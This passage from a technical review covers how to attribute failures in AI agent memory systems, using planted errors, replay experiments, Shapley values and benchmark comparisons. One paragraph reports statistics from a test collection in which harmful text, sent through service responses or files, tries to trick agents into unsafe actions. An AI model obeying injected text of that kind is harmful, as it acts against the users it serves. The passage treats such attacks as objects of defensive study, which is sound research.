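| Fact omitted from a record | 130 | 28% | 3% | 62% |
| Fact distorted in a record | 133 | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| Fact lost in an update | 11 | 45% | 0% | 80% |
| Evidence moved out of the search results | 289 | 45% | No control | Not applicable |

Distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points (95% interval 35 to 53). Nearly all the wrong answers cited the damaged record as evidence, so a developer who checks only whether an answer has support in memory would accept almost all of them.

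The same table also shows why finding a damaged record and a wrong answer in the same log is good reason to suspect the record, but not proof that it caused the error. After a distortion, the agent still answered correctly 55% of the time, often because another record or an image contained the right value. Distortions raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when no other source contained the right value, but by only 10 when one did.

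The researchers also moved two distractors, records that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer, to the top of the search results. The agent then gave a wrong answer 8% of the time. It did so just as often when they moved up the two least similar records instead. This is compatible with the evidence that similar entries cause errors, because here the right record always stayed in the results. In the AgingBench runs, similar entries did much of their damage by pushing the right record out.

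These results come from one model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which wrote the memories, edited them and judged the answers. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, one at a time. The experiment is much better evidence of what a given error can do than of how often agents make such errors.

Because the researchers knew where each error began, they could also test whether the agent's model could find it. In 247 failures caused by planted errors, the model named the right stage 67% of the time, but the test was lenient. The model had up to five rounds, and a diagnosis counted if any round named the right stage. From the second round on, it was also told that its earlier answers had been judged wrong. The system has only four stages, so a model that named each in turn would also do well. When it was not told that its answer was wrong, the model detected no problem in two thirds of the distortions.

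### The answer may change anyway

A single right answer after a repair may be luck, and Jiang and colleagues measured how much this matters. After planting their errors they had 267 wrong answers. They restored just the missing or altered fact, asked again, and repeated the question with the clean and the damaged memory. The answers divided as follows:

| Result | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Right again once the fact was restored | 209 |
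| A chance change, or also wrong under the control | 55 |
| Still wrong with the fact restored | 3 |

So 55 of the 267 wrong answers that followed a planted error, about one in five, can't be blamed on it. The distractors probably account for many of these. Judging by the percentages, about 26 of the 267 wrong answers followed a distractor, and distractors did no more harm than their control. Without the extra runs, all 55 would have looked like damage from the planted error.

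How many runs a developer needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose an agent gives the right library number 40% of the time, and 80% of the time after a real repair. With *n* runs before and *n* runs after, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) / *n*) = √(0.4 / *n*)

With five runs each, this is 28 points, so the 40-point improvement could easily be luck. With 20 runs each, it is 14 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the agent had failed every time before the repair and succeeded every time after it, far fewer runs would be enough.

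### The argument for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log can't show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. They cite MAST, a list of 14 ways groups of agents fail. Its makers found that one of these, failing to verify results, "appear[s] frequently even in successful runs."

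Pakhomov and Nijkamp give another example from their own work, using a large collection of tests in which someone tries to trick an agent into an unsafe action. In 84.6% of the test cases, the harmful text was sent through the response of an outside service rather than through a local file. The share among successful attacks was almost the same, at 84.9%, so that figure alone isn't evidence that service responses are more dangerous. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the kind of harm, they couldn't detect any difference between the two routes.

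The same mistake is easy to make with memory. If an agent searches its store before every answer, every wrong answer follows a search, so counting how many failed runs include a search can't show whether searches cause the failures.

Their remedy is to stop the agent partway through a task, save its complete state, change only the history the agent can see, and let it continue. They describe four kinds of change, which would look like this in the library case:

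| Change to the history | Library example |
|---|---|
| Correct the error | Replace 98723 with 46912 in the note about the user |
| Keep the words but change their source | Present the same note as a message from the user |
| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Replace the relatives' numbers with remarks about the weather |
| Add an error to a clean history | Put 98723 into the note of an agent that had the right number |

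Changing the source of a claim in a test can make a large difference. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared among the model's own thoughts.

Correcting the history isn't always enough, because the error may already have affected things outside the history. If the agent has booked a study room using the uncle's number, correcting the note doesn't change the booking. To measure the error's full effect, the developer has to go back to a point before the error or change both the note and the booking.

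### Checking that the restored agent is the same agent

A rerun is useful only if the restored agent behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved and restored 24 states, then continued the task from each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored data matched the saved data byte for byte.

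Even so, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The software decides which calls fail by using a sequence of random numbers, and the saved data didn't include the current position in that sequence. When the researchers saved the position too, all 24 runs matched.

Comparing the restored copies with one another wouldn't have revealed the problem. Five copies of each state, all started in the same way, agreed in every case, but they were all wrong in the same way. Only a comparison with the original run could show this. Similarly, if a developer restores an agent's notes from a backup but runs the agent with today's date, every copy might wrongly agree that an appointment has passed.

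The differences did not change the final grade in any run, because the script kept retrying failed calls until they worked. Nobody has yet measured how much such differences would affect an agent run by a language model, which might respond to a failed call by doing something else.

An exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent a few requests to a hosted model with identical text and the same random seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. Four replies is a tiny sample, and the model was running with high randomness, but the result suggests that most developers will have to compare success rates over many runs instead of expecting one run to repeat.

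Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a two-part reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should show what happens when they remove, replace or re-attribute that thing, or should use a method that others have checked against such experiments. They should also report a replay certificate, which measures how closely the restored agent matches the original when nobody has edited its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method that reports one. They have only planned their own full experiment, so no one has yet shown that the standard is workable at scale.

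### The cost of replaying a memory

Deng and colleagues give two reasons for not rerunning memory systems. The first is that rerunning the system to test every operation that might be at fault would take far too much work. To test an early note, for example, the developer has to correct it, rebuild the memory and replay perhaps hundreds of later conversations.

This is a good reason not to test every operation, but a weak reason not to test the one or two that already look suspicious in the log. Many tests also don't need a full replay. For example, the developer can find out whether the search or the reader is at fault by asking the question again with the store unchanged. Jiang and colleagues did replay whole conversations, twice for each error they planted in the records, but they used a fairly small model.

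The other objection is that a rerun may not test what the developer intended. The definition of a decisive fault assumes that everything after the correction works perfectly, but in real software later steps can also fail. Suppose the developer restores the sports shop to the note about the tennis racket, and a later update deletes the shop again. The answer stays wrong, and the developer might conclude that the first update was harmless.

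Only three of 267 answers stayed wrong after Jiang and colleagues restored the fact, but this is weak evidence that the problem is rare. They restored the fact in the final memory, after all the updates, and used only questions that the agent could answer with a clean memory. Both choices remove most of the later faults that worry Deng and colleagues.

Even an unsuccessful repair is informative, because it shows that correcting that note alone won't help the user, which is often what the developer most wants to know. The definition identifies where the information was first lost, while the rerun shows what would change the answer in the system as it is.

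Another weakness of replaying old conversations is that a corrected agent would have replied differently, and the user might then have said something else. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the user. It compared ten memory set-ups in live conversations and again on conversations recorded with a different assistant. The set-up that ranked first in the live conversations ranked fourth on the recorded ones. Most scores changed by only a few points, so a replay is still a reasonable approximation, but small differences in a replay may not hold up in real use.

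### Testing log analysis on planted failures

The proposed standard allows log analysis if someone has checked the method against experiments. Researchers need many failures with known causes to do that check.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) provides failures with known causes for agents in general. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point, introduces one fault, and lets the agent continue. If the run then fails, the step with the fault is known to be the cause. The collection contains 12,326 such failures from 26 existing tests, compared with the 160 that Deng and colleagues' annotators labeled by hand. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it also lacks a measured replay certificate, so the claim that the first part is replayed exactly rests on the design rather than on measurement.

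An earlier project, *AgenTracer* (2025), also made labelled failures by replaying runs and planting faults. The reasoning models of the time generally identified the cause less than 10% of the time. A small model trained on these failures beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18 points. The older models' low scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the training result suggests that models can learn to diagnose failures from planted examples.

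That skill is less certain to carry over to natural failures. A planted fault is a single, definite mistake in a run that was otherwise going well, while a natural failure may build up from several small mistakes. Both projects also deal mainly with single tasks, where the cause is somewhere in the current log, but a memory fault may have occurred months earlier.

A model that analyses a log can also be allowed to run code and tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which looks into failures on a software engineering test and decides, among other things, whether the agent or the test was at fault. The researchers compared three models, each with only the text of the log, with permission to look through files, and with permission to run code and tests. GPT-5.2 Codex running code got the best result, with an agreement with human labels of 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and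 1 is perfect. Agreement between humans was 0.93. Running code didn't help every model equally, and a model also has to know which experiment would settle the question.

For a memory fault, the developer can combine the two approaches in a similar way. The trace narrows thousands of operations to a few likely causes, and a rerun tests each one. In the library case, the trace might show that an update in April replaced 46912 with 98723. The developer then corrects that note in one copy of the store, makes a harmless edit to the same note in another copy, and asks the agent for the number 20 times with each copy.

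### When the memory can't be inspected

Someone who builds on another company's assistant may have no trace and no access to the memory store, but they can still ask the agent questions to narrow down the cause.

Cheng and colleagues do this with a simulated user whose circumstances change over time. After each period, they ask the agent questions that require personal advice, such as what to do given the user's experience and schedule. They also ask directly about each fact that the advice depends on. They then sort the failures by comparing the answers:

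| The agent's answers | Cheng and colleagues' label |
|---|---|
| It knows every relevant fact but gives the wrong advice | Utilization failure |
| It doesn't know a fact now and didn't know it just after the user gave it | Write failure |
| It knew the fact just after the user gave it but doesn't know it now | Read failure |

The library user could do something similar. If the agent gives 46912 on the day the user mentions it and 98723 a month later, it must have taken in the right number at first. If it gives the right number when asked but books the study room with the wrong one, it has failed to use a number it could recall.

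Each label can cover more than one cause. A "write failure" means only that the agent couldn't produce a fact soon after hearing it. The fact may be in the store, but the search may have missed it. Cheng and colleagues' results show this happening. Their RAG system had more write failures than an agent that kept the conversation in its context, although RAG stores the text of the conversation. Changing the number of memories a search returns has no direct effect on what the agent stores, yet it changed the rate of write failures more than the other two rates. A "read failure" is just as ambiguous, because an agent that deleted a fact after the first question would also answer correctly then and fail later.

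Asking about individual facts is even more useful when the answer depends on many of them. *MemDerive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that the agent has to work out because they appear nowhere in the history. In a simplified example, the agent has to count Vera's business trips outside her home country. She is based in Ashfell, in Corvia, and has three trips planned. Two are to cities abroad. The third was too, until someone cancelled the hotel and booked one in Corby, another city in Corvia, so the right answer is two.

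Suppose the agent says three. Gao and colleagues would ask the agent about each step leading to the answer, such as which country Vera lives in and where the third trip is going. A program has worked out the right answer to each question from a hidden, exact version of the history. The places are fictional, so the agent can't rely on its training. They work back from the final answer to find the earliest steps that the agent gets wrong.

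Gao and colleagues ask about each step both on its own and as part of the larger question that needs it. Most of the time, an agent that had missed a fact while answering the larger question gave it correctly when asked directly. They call such facts "ungathered". If the agent knows that the third trip now goes to Corby but still counts it as a foreign trip, the hotel change is in its memory, but the agent failed to combine it with the other facts.

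They then tested this explanation by building the final answer from the agent's own answers to the smaller questions, which raised accuracy by up to 30 points. This is the kind of intervention Pakhomov and Nijkamp want, although it doesn't require access to the agent's memory or a saved state.

On the full set of 1,503 questions, the four memory systems answered between 30% and 48% correctly, while an ordinary keyword search over the original records scored 58%. The same model answered 96% correctly when it received exactly the events it needed, so the reader wasn't the main problem.

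A direct question usually makes the record easier to find, because the two share words. As with the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, a correct reply is good evidence that the fact is still in memory, but a wrong one is much weaker evidence that it is gone. It also helps to ask a copy of the agent, or to use a mode that saves nothing. Otherwise, an agent that takes notes on every conversation may record the question and its own wrong answer, then repeat that answer next time.

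## Does a wrong answer have one cause?

Most methods for explaining an agent's error attribute it to a single stage or operation. This works well when there is only one fault. But a memory system can have several faults at once, and fixing any one of them alone may leave the answer wrong.

### The case for naming one cause

A report that the notes, the search and the reader all contributed to a wrong library number may be true, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to repair first. Deng and colleagues found that naming one operation helped, even though their method often picked the wrong one. An automatic prompt editor improved Mem0 when they told it which operation the method had picked, and made Mem0 worse when they didn't.

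When there is only one fault, the tests also agree. Suppose a summary dropped 46912 and everything else works. Putting the number back corrects the answer, but improving the search or the reader does not. Deng and colleagues look for the operation with the earliest decisive fault, and in this case that is also the operation the engineer has to repair. They deliberately chose this simpler case and acknowledge that real failures may involve several independent faults.

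### Two faults at once

Suppose the agent has recorded the uncle's number incorrectly as 46912, and the search also ranks that note too low to return it. Either fault alone would produce a wrong answer, so the developer has to fix both.

Now suppose the agent keeps both notes and a searchable archive of the original conversations. The notes omit 46912, and the archive search misses it. The agent needs the number from only one source, so fixing either the notes or the search corrects the answer.

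| What is wrong | After repairing only the notes | After repairing only the search | After repairing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the notes are faulty | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Each fault is enough to cause the error | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The error needs both faults | Right | Right | Right |

When either of two faults is enough to cause a wrong answer, a developer who tests each repair separately will find neither fault, because the answer stays wrong after each repair. When the error occurs only if both faults are present, either repair corrects the answer, so each fault will seem to be the whole cause.

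Looking for the earliest decisive fault doesn't solve this. It means assuming that every later step works perfectly, so when the number is mislabelled, we would blame the note, although correcting the note alone wouldn't help the user. When the notes omit the number and the archive search misses it, both faults count as decisive, and we would pick the earlier one even if the search were much easier to fix.

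Sometimes correcting any single operation isn't enough to fix the answer. Deng and colleagues give the example of a memory that serves several users and has to combine facts from their separate stores, two of which contain errors. They propose a "decisive error set", a group of faults for which correcting all of them fixes the answer but correcting only some does not. They haven't extended their method to find such sets.

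Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, tested a similar idea on simulated payments. Scripted programs dealt with problem payments, relying on messages that could arrive late, twice or not at all. Sharma took cases that a program handled without loss, planted known faults in the messages, and checked that the program then lost money. Each case also contained harmless faults as decoys. The table shows how often three methods named a true cause:

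| How the faults combine | Cases | Blame the earliest late or missing message | Repair one message at a time | Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault causes the loss | 169 | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| The loss needs both faults | 126 | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Either fault is enough | 70 | 53% | 0% | 100% |

The zero is by design, because Sharma built those 70 cases so that no single repair would help. The perfect scores also depend heavily on the setting. Every case replays exactly, and in the 320 cases Sharma checked, the smallest set never had more than two messages. With a language model, a developer would have to run every combination many times, and ten suspect messages make 45 pairs.

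A method can also identify only the causes it can change. When Sharma limited the tests to the programs' own decisions, the tests wrongly attributed the loss to the program in all 365 cases where faulty messages had caused it. Similarly, a developer who only tries different readers will never discover that the notes are wrong.

### When an answer needs several memories

Some questions, such as how many hours the user has spent gaming in total, need facts from several conversations. One missing fact is enough to make the answer wrong, so if three are missing, restoring one or two may not correct it.

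Behnam and Wang studied 30 such questions from LongMemEval, which together require 113 memories. The reader received up to six memories from a store of about 490. It answered correctly 73% of the time when it had all the required memories, and about 20% of the time when any were missing, whether it had most of them or only a few.

Questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer, which could account for part of the jump. Even with all the evidence, the reader still failed 27% of the time. But the pattern is a good reason not to rule out a missing memory as a cause just because restoring that memory alone didn't help.

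Behnam and Wang also show why deleting memories can be a poor test of what they are worth. They removed memories from the store at random and asked the questions again. In 52.2% of these trials the search returned exactly the same memories as before, so the reader saw the same text and the trial revealed nothing. For a given question, the effect of having memory *m* in the store is

*U*(*m*) = *P*(*m* is retrieved) × *U*ᵣ(*m*)

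where *U*ᵣ(*m*) is the effect of *m* once the reader receives it. If the search never returns *m*, then *U*(*m*) is zero, however useful *m* would have been.

For example, one question asked which streaming service the user had most recently started using. The answer was Disney+, and one of the required messages mentioned a free trial of it the month before. The search ranked that message 23rd of 458. It never reached the reader in 90 trials of random deletion, so its estimated effect was exactly zero.

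The researchers then reserved two of the six places for randomly chosen memories. The Disney+ message reached the reader in six of 90 trials, and the average score was 0.70 higher in those six, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the effect is very uncertain (the standard error is 0.33), but the search, not the message, clearly caused the earlier zero.

Across all questions, random placement gave a required memory a higher estimate than an unneeded one 66% of the time, a modest improvement over 54% for random deletion and 50% for guessing. The researchers also made sure the required memories were among those placed at random, which a developer investigating a real complaint couldn't do.

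The deletion test correctly shows that removing the Disney+ message wouldn't change today's answer. But the search needs repair, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the message is useless and perhaps delete it for good.

### Shares depend on the order of repair

Combined faults also affect the accounting in AgingBench. In the earlier invented example, the agent's accuracy was 0.50 with its own writing and retrieval, 0.70 with perfect retrieval, and 0.96 with both perfect. Suppose the developer also tries perfect writing with the agent's own retrieval, which AgingBench doesn't do, and gets 0.60. The shares are then:

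| Order of replacement | Retrieval's share | Writing's share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first, then writing | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.96 − 0.70 = 0.26 |
| Writing first, then retrieval | 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The order in which the same agent's faults are repaired changes which one looks bigger. Repairing retrieval alone adds 0.20 and repairing writing alone adds 0.10, but repairing both adds 0.46. The extra 0.16 comes from questions that need both repairs, and it is all credited to whichever repair is made last. Writing therefore looks like the bigger problem when it is repaired last (0.26 against 0.20), while retrieval looks more than three times as bad as writing when retrieval is repaired last (0.36 against 0.10).

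The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. With two stages, it gives each stage half of the extra 0.16. The shares no longer depend on an arbitrary order, and they still add up to 0.46.

But the average isn't a forecast of what a repair will achieve. The example is system A in this table, and the other two systems have the same Shapley values, 0.28 for retrieval and 0.18 for writing:

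| System | No repair | Perfect retrieval only | Perfect writing only | Both perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

An engineer with time to repair only the search could gain up to 20 points in system A, 28 in B and 36 in C. In A, most of the benefit comes from doing both repairs. In C, repairing the search alone gives most of it, and repairing the notes afterwards adds only 10 points. The Shapley values don't show this difference because they are averages, so the engineer should look at the four accuracies. Shapley values are more useful for dividing responsibility, for example between two teams or suppliers.

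It also requires testing many more combinations as the number of parts grows, because each part can be either the original or a perfect version. Two parts make four combinations, and ten make 1,024.

### When a repair makes things worse

Correctly fixing one part of a system can make the final answer worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a program that writes captions for pictures. One part lists words for what it detects in the picture. A language model then turns the words into possible captions without seeing the picture, and a third part chooses the best caption.

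The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one part at a time, ran the rest of the program on the corrected output, and had people judge the captions for 1,000 pictures.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
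| The final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 points. That drop could be chance, but individual pictures show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the word list wrongly included "computer". After people removed that word, the language model wrote about a person instead, because it gave a low probability to a bear in glasses.

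Nushi and colleagues conclude that a better word list needs a better language model to go with it. On average, though, the three parts interacted little. Correcting them separately added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while correcting all three together added 29.1. So interactions can strongly affect one answer but barely change a system's overall scores.

Behnam and Wang found a similar case in memory. The user had spent 140 hours gaming in total, and one of the required memories mentioned 10 hours on one game. Giving the reader this memory lowered its average score by 0.26, with a standard error of 0.07, because the reader tended to report that figure instead of the total. A developer who improved the search just enough to find this memory might see worse answers and undo the improvement, even though a correct answer requires the memory.

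### One early fault and many wrong results

A fault can also spread, so one missing fact leads to many wrong results. Mehrotra and colleagues measured this with a 64-step task. At each step, the model adds a new number to two earlier results and keeps the last four digits. A step can need any of the previous 16 results, but in one run the model could see only the latest 12.

The first wrong answer came at step 14, the first step that needed a result the model could no longer access. By the end, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 were wrong because the model had correctly added numbers that were already wrong. The model made no arithmetic errors.

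When the model could see only eight results, accuracy averaged 16.1% over nine runs with three models. It would have been about 36% if each missing input had spoiled only its own step. In the store-and-recall task described earlier, where mistakes can't spread, accuracy was 77.3% with the same limit. Missing information doesn't always cause an error that spreads, or any error at all. If the task is to find the largest of several numbers, a missing number doesn't change the answer when another is larger.

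The first run's failure can be described as 45 wrong answers, 19 missing inputs, or a single cause, the limit of 12 results. The most useful description depends on what the developer can change. Raising the limit to 16 would supply every input, while correcting the 45 answers one by one would leave the agent just as likely to fail next time.

An agent that chooses its own next step may spread a fault or recover from it. For example, a bad result in the first search can lead to a badly worded second one, but a later search can also find what the first one missed. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults in agents that answer a question through several searches. They let the agent continue after each fault, then tested whether several methods could identify the altered search.

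One method looked for the earliest search whose results lacked the words of the correct answer. It was right in 91% of the failures that began with the first search and in none of those that began later, because it nearly always named the first search. When the failure began with the second or third search, the other methods were right 25% to 48% of the time, even though they too had access to the correct answer. These figures come from only 57 failures, but they are a reason not to blame the earliest suspicious step automatically.

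### Redoing a step and everything after it

To test whether a step caused a failure, a developer can go back to that step and let the agent choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this many times for each step. It keeps the earlier steps unchanged, has the same model make a new choice, and continues the run from there. It then compares how often the new runs fail.

The effect of redoing a step is hard to interpret because the agent also makes all its later choices again. Suppose an agent searches for the library's number, decides which number to use, and books the study room. It picks the uncle's number 30% of the time, and did so in the run that failed. Redoing either the search or the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, but redoing the search helps only because the agent then repeats the decision. Redoing the booking leaves the rate at 100% because the agent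 has already chosen the number.

Shah therefore picks the latest step where a new choice still makes a clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision. Deng and colleagues instead look for the earliest decisive fault. The two rules can lead to different steps in the same run, because Deng and colleagues' rule is for finding where the trouble began, while Shah's is for finding when the agent last had a good chance of avoiding it.

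The same difficulty probably explains another result from Pothuru and colleagues. In 51 failures, they had changed a fact in the results of the second search. Repairing one search at a time identified the faulty search 59% of the time when the other searches were left unchanged, but only 14% of the time when the agent redid everything after the repair. The tests began with the first search, and repairing it meant the agent also redid the second search, this time without the planted error. The answer could then come out right, and the test would wrongly identify the first search as the cause.

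The point of commitment is still a single step, so it can't describe a failure that needs two mistakes. If the developer redoes either step and leaves the other mistake in place, the redone step seems to account for almost the whole failure. The two effects then add up to almost twice the real total. For these cases, Shah uses Shapley values, which divide the total effect among the steps. One artificial run had three steps and failed only if two specific steps both went wrong. Redoing everything would have lowered the chance of failure by 91 percentage points. The method assigned 44 points to one of those two steps, 45 to the other and almost none to the third.

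Shah checked the method on small artificial examples like this one, where the right answer was known. The method has another weakness in memory systems. Redoing a step helps only if the agent might act differently the second time. A program that cuts off the end of every long summary will remove 46912 each time, so redoing that step would make it look harmless. The developer then has to change something instead, for example by putting the number back. Shah's software can also do this, by replacing the result of a step or editing the history before the agent continues.

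## Which stage fails most often, and does repairing it help?

A developer with time to improve only one part of a memory system would want to know which part fails most often. Five studies from 2026 give different answers.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use what they remember to fill in a software tool's settings, such as the city in a weather search. Jiang and colleagues looked for the stage that caused each wrong answer one agent gave. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with a plain search of the original conversation. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked about the same facts in several ways. Their paper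 is also called *MemTrace* but is unrelated to the one by Deng and colleagues.

| Study | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The search method changed average accuracy by 20 points, and the writing method changed it by 3 to 8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Of 394 failures with a known source, 38% began in answering, 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating |
| Shen and colleagues | Missed retrieval is the most common failure, but unused evidence becomes more common as systems improve |
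| Zhou and colleagues | Two systems keep the information but often fail to retrieve it, while four lose much of it in writing |
| Long and colleagues | Systems failed to use evidence about ten times as often as the evidence was out of reach |

Most of these findings can be true at once, because the studies tested different systems and counted different things as a retrieval failure.

### How much the search method matters

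Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini and 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. One memory kept the conversation in pieces of three turns, another held facts extracted in the style of Mem0, and the third held one summary per session. They searched each by embedding, by keyword, and by a combination in which GPT-5.2 chose the best results from both searches. The reader always received five items. The percentages of correct answers were:

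| Memory | Embedding search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Combined search averaged 77.2% and keyword search 57.1%. Keyword search causes most of that 20-point gap, since embedding search averaged within 4 points of combined search. With either embedding or combined search, storing the original conversation beat storing summaries by about 8 points. So for a developer who already uses either one, the choice of what to store matters more than the choice between the two searches.

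The reported range of 3 to 8 points for writing also looks too low, because with keyword search the summaries scored 13 points higher than the extracted facts.

Five items can also cover very different amounts of the conversation. Five pieces of the original cover 15 of about 600 turns, while five summaries cover five whole sessions. This may be one reason the summaries did best with keyword search, which often misses the right piece.

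Which kind of memory scores higher can depend on the quality of the embedding model. When Zhou and colleagues searched the original turns in LongMemEval with MiniLM, an older embedding model, 63.2% of the answers were correct. With a newer model, 78.0% were correct. LightMem, which extracts facts and searches them with MiniLM, scored 64.0%. Extraction was therefore slightly better than the original text when both used MiniLM, but 14 points worse when the original text was searched with the newer model.

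### Why better systems seem to have worse readers

Yuan and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by stage. For the memory that kept the original conversation, the results were:

| Search | Retrieval failures, share of all questions | Use failures, share of all questions | Use failures, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 35.3% | 5.1% | 13% |
| Embedding | 15.8% | 5.4% | 24% |
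| Combined | 11.4% | 6.2% | 33% |

Use failures became only slightly more common, but their share of errors more than doubled because retrieval failures became much rarer. The small rise in use failures may also be real. Each wrong answer gets only one label, so when the search misses the evidence, we can't tell whether the reader would have misread it.

The shift in *Mem2ActBench* may be partly the same effect. Shen and colleagues tested seven memory systems on 400 tasks in which the user refers to something from an earlier conversation without repeating it. In the weaker systems, most failures were missed retrievals. In the stronger ones, agents had the evidence but didn't use it more often than in the weaker ones, though missed retrieval was still the largest category of failure.

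Another of their experiments gives a different impression. They scored the tool settings with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values and has a maximum of 100. The agent scored 10.0 with no memories, 30.7 with the best ordinary search, and 53.8 with exactly the memories it needed. Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because perfect retrieval adds 23 points over the best search. But even with the right memories, the agent falls 46 points short of a perfect score. Under AgingBench's method, those 46 points would count as use error, twice the size of the retrieval error.

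Some of those 46 points probably have little to do with memory. When the user never gave a value and the tool's default should have applied, the models often made one up. Some of the expected answers may also be wrong, since expert reviewers rejected 13% of a sample of the cleaned-up histories the tasks depend on. The agents also ran on Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so a current model would probably use the evidence better.

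### One failure with three names

The studies also disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins. Here is how three of them would classify some ways of failing to give the user's library number, 46912:

| What happened to the number | Yuan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never wrote it down | Retrieval | Writing | Use |
| The agent stored it, but the search ranked it too low | Retrieval | Retrieval | Use |
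| It reached the reader, but a relative's number misled the reader | Use | Retrieval | Use |

Yuan and colleagues count a retrieval failure whenever the reader didn't receive enough information, even if the memory never contained it. With combined search, retrieval failures affected 11.4% of questions when the memory held the complete original conversation and 18.2% when it held summaries. Details missing from the summaries probably account for much of the 6.8-point difference.

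Jiang and colleagues separate writing from retrieval, but they count a mistake as a retrieval failure when the search returns the right record along with others that mislead the reader. This makes sense if the developer plans to improve the search next. Retrieval will look more reliable in a study that counts the same mistakes as reader failures.

The last column assumes that the evidence was available whenever a simple embedding search could find the session in which the user had stated the fact. Long and colleagues ran this search for 300 questions, and it found the session for 279 of them. For 220 of those 279, the answer was still wrong, so they counted the evidence as available but unused. The ratio of ten to one compares these 220 cases with the 21 in which the search missed the session.

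Long and colleagues applied the same check to all 13 memory systems they tested, regardless of what each system had stored or retrieved. Mem0, for example, failed on 234 of the 279 questions. But Mem0 answers from extracted facts, so it may never have had some of the evidence it supposedly failed to use. The researchers acknowledge that finding the right session doesn't mean the relevant passage reaches the reader, and that the ratio depends on the search they chose.

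They then gave the evidence directly to the reader, GPT-4o mini. On 80 questions about how a fact had changed over time, accuracy rose from an average of 16.9% across the 13 systems to 82.5%. The starting figure is low partly by design, since half of the questions were ones that all 13 systems had failed. But a rise that large is good evidence that the reader can answer such questions when it is given the right passages.

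Long and colleagues take this as confirmation that the problem is using evidence rather than finding it. AgingBench would attribute the same result mainly to writing and retrieval, because accuracy rose when perfect substitutes replaced those stages. The two diagnoses suggest different repairs. A developer who reads "use failure" might switch to a better reader, when the system needs to pick out the relevant passages and put them in order.

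"Use failure" is a fair description of the errors in systems that give the reader the whole history. In one such system, based on Qwen3.5-35B, accuracy on questions about change fell from 49.0% early in the history to 6.7% near the end. The system has no separate store or search, so the most likely explanation is that the reader often failed to assemble the answer from a long text.

Jiang and colleagues' percentages are also uncertain because they couldn't identify the source stage for 73 of the 467 failures. To find the source, they replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. Depending on which stages caused those 73 failures, answering accounts for 32% to 48% of all failures and retrieval for 29% to 44%, so either could be the more common source. The agent also used a model with only four billion parameters, and a larger model would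 probably make fewer mistakes in answering.

### Memory design and the kind of question

Zhou and colleagues ran a test similar to the one in AgingBench on BEAM, a set of long conversations annotated to show which turns support each answer. For each memory system, they found the notes it had made from those turns and gave them to the reader. Separately, they gave the reader the original turns.

With this perfect search, MemoryBank and A-Mem scored nearly as well as the original conversation. With an ordinary search, their best results across 64 combinations of search method and amount of text were 21 to 22 points lower, so retrieval is the larger problem for these two systems. Mem0, LightMem, SimpleMem and HyperMem stayed well below the original conversation even with perfect search, so their notes had lost or damaged information the reader needed.

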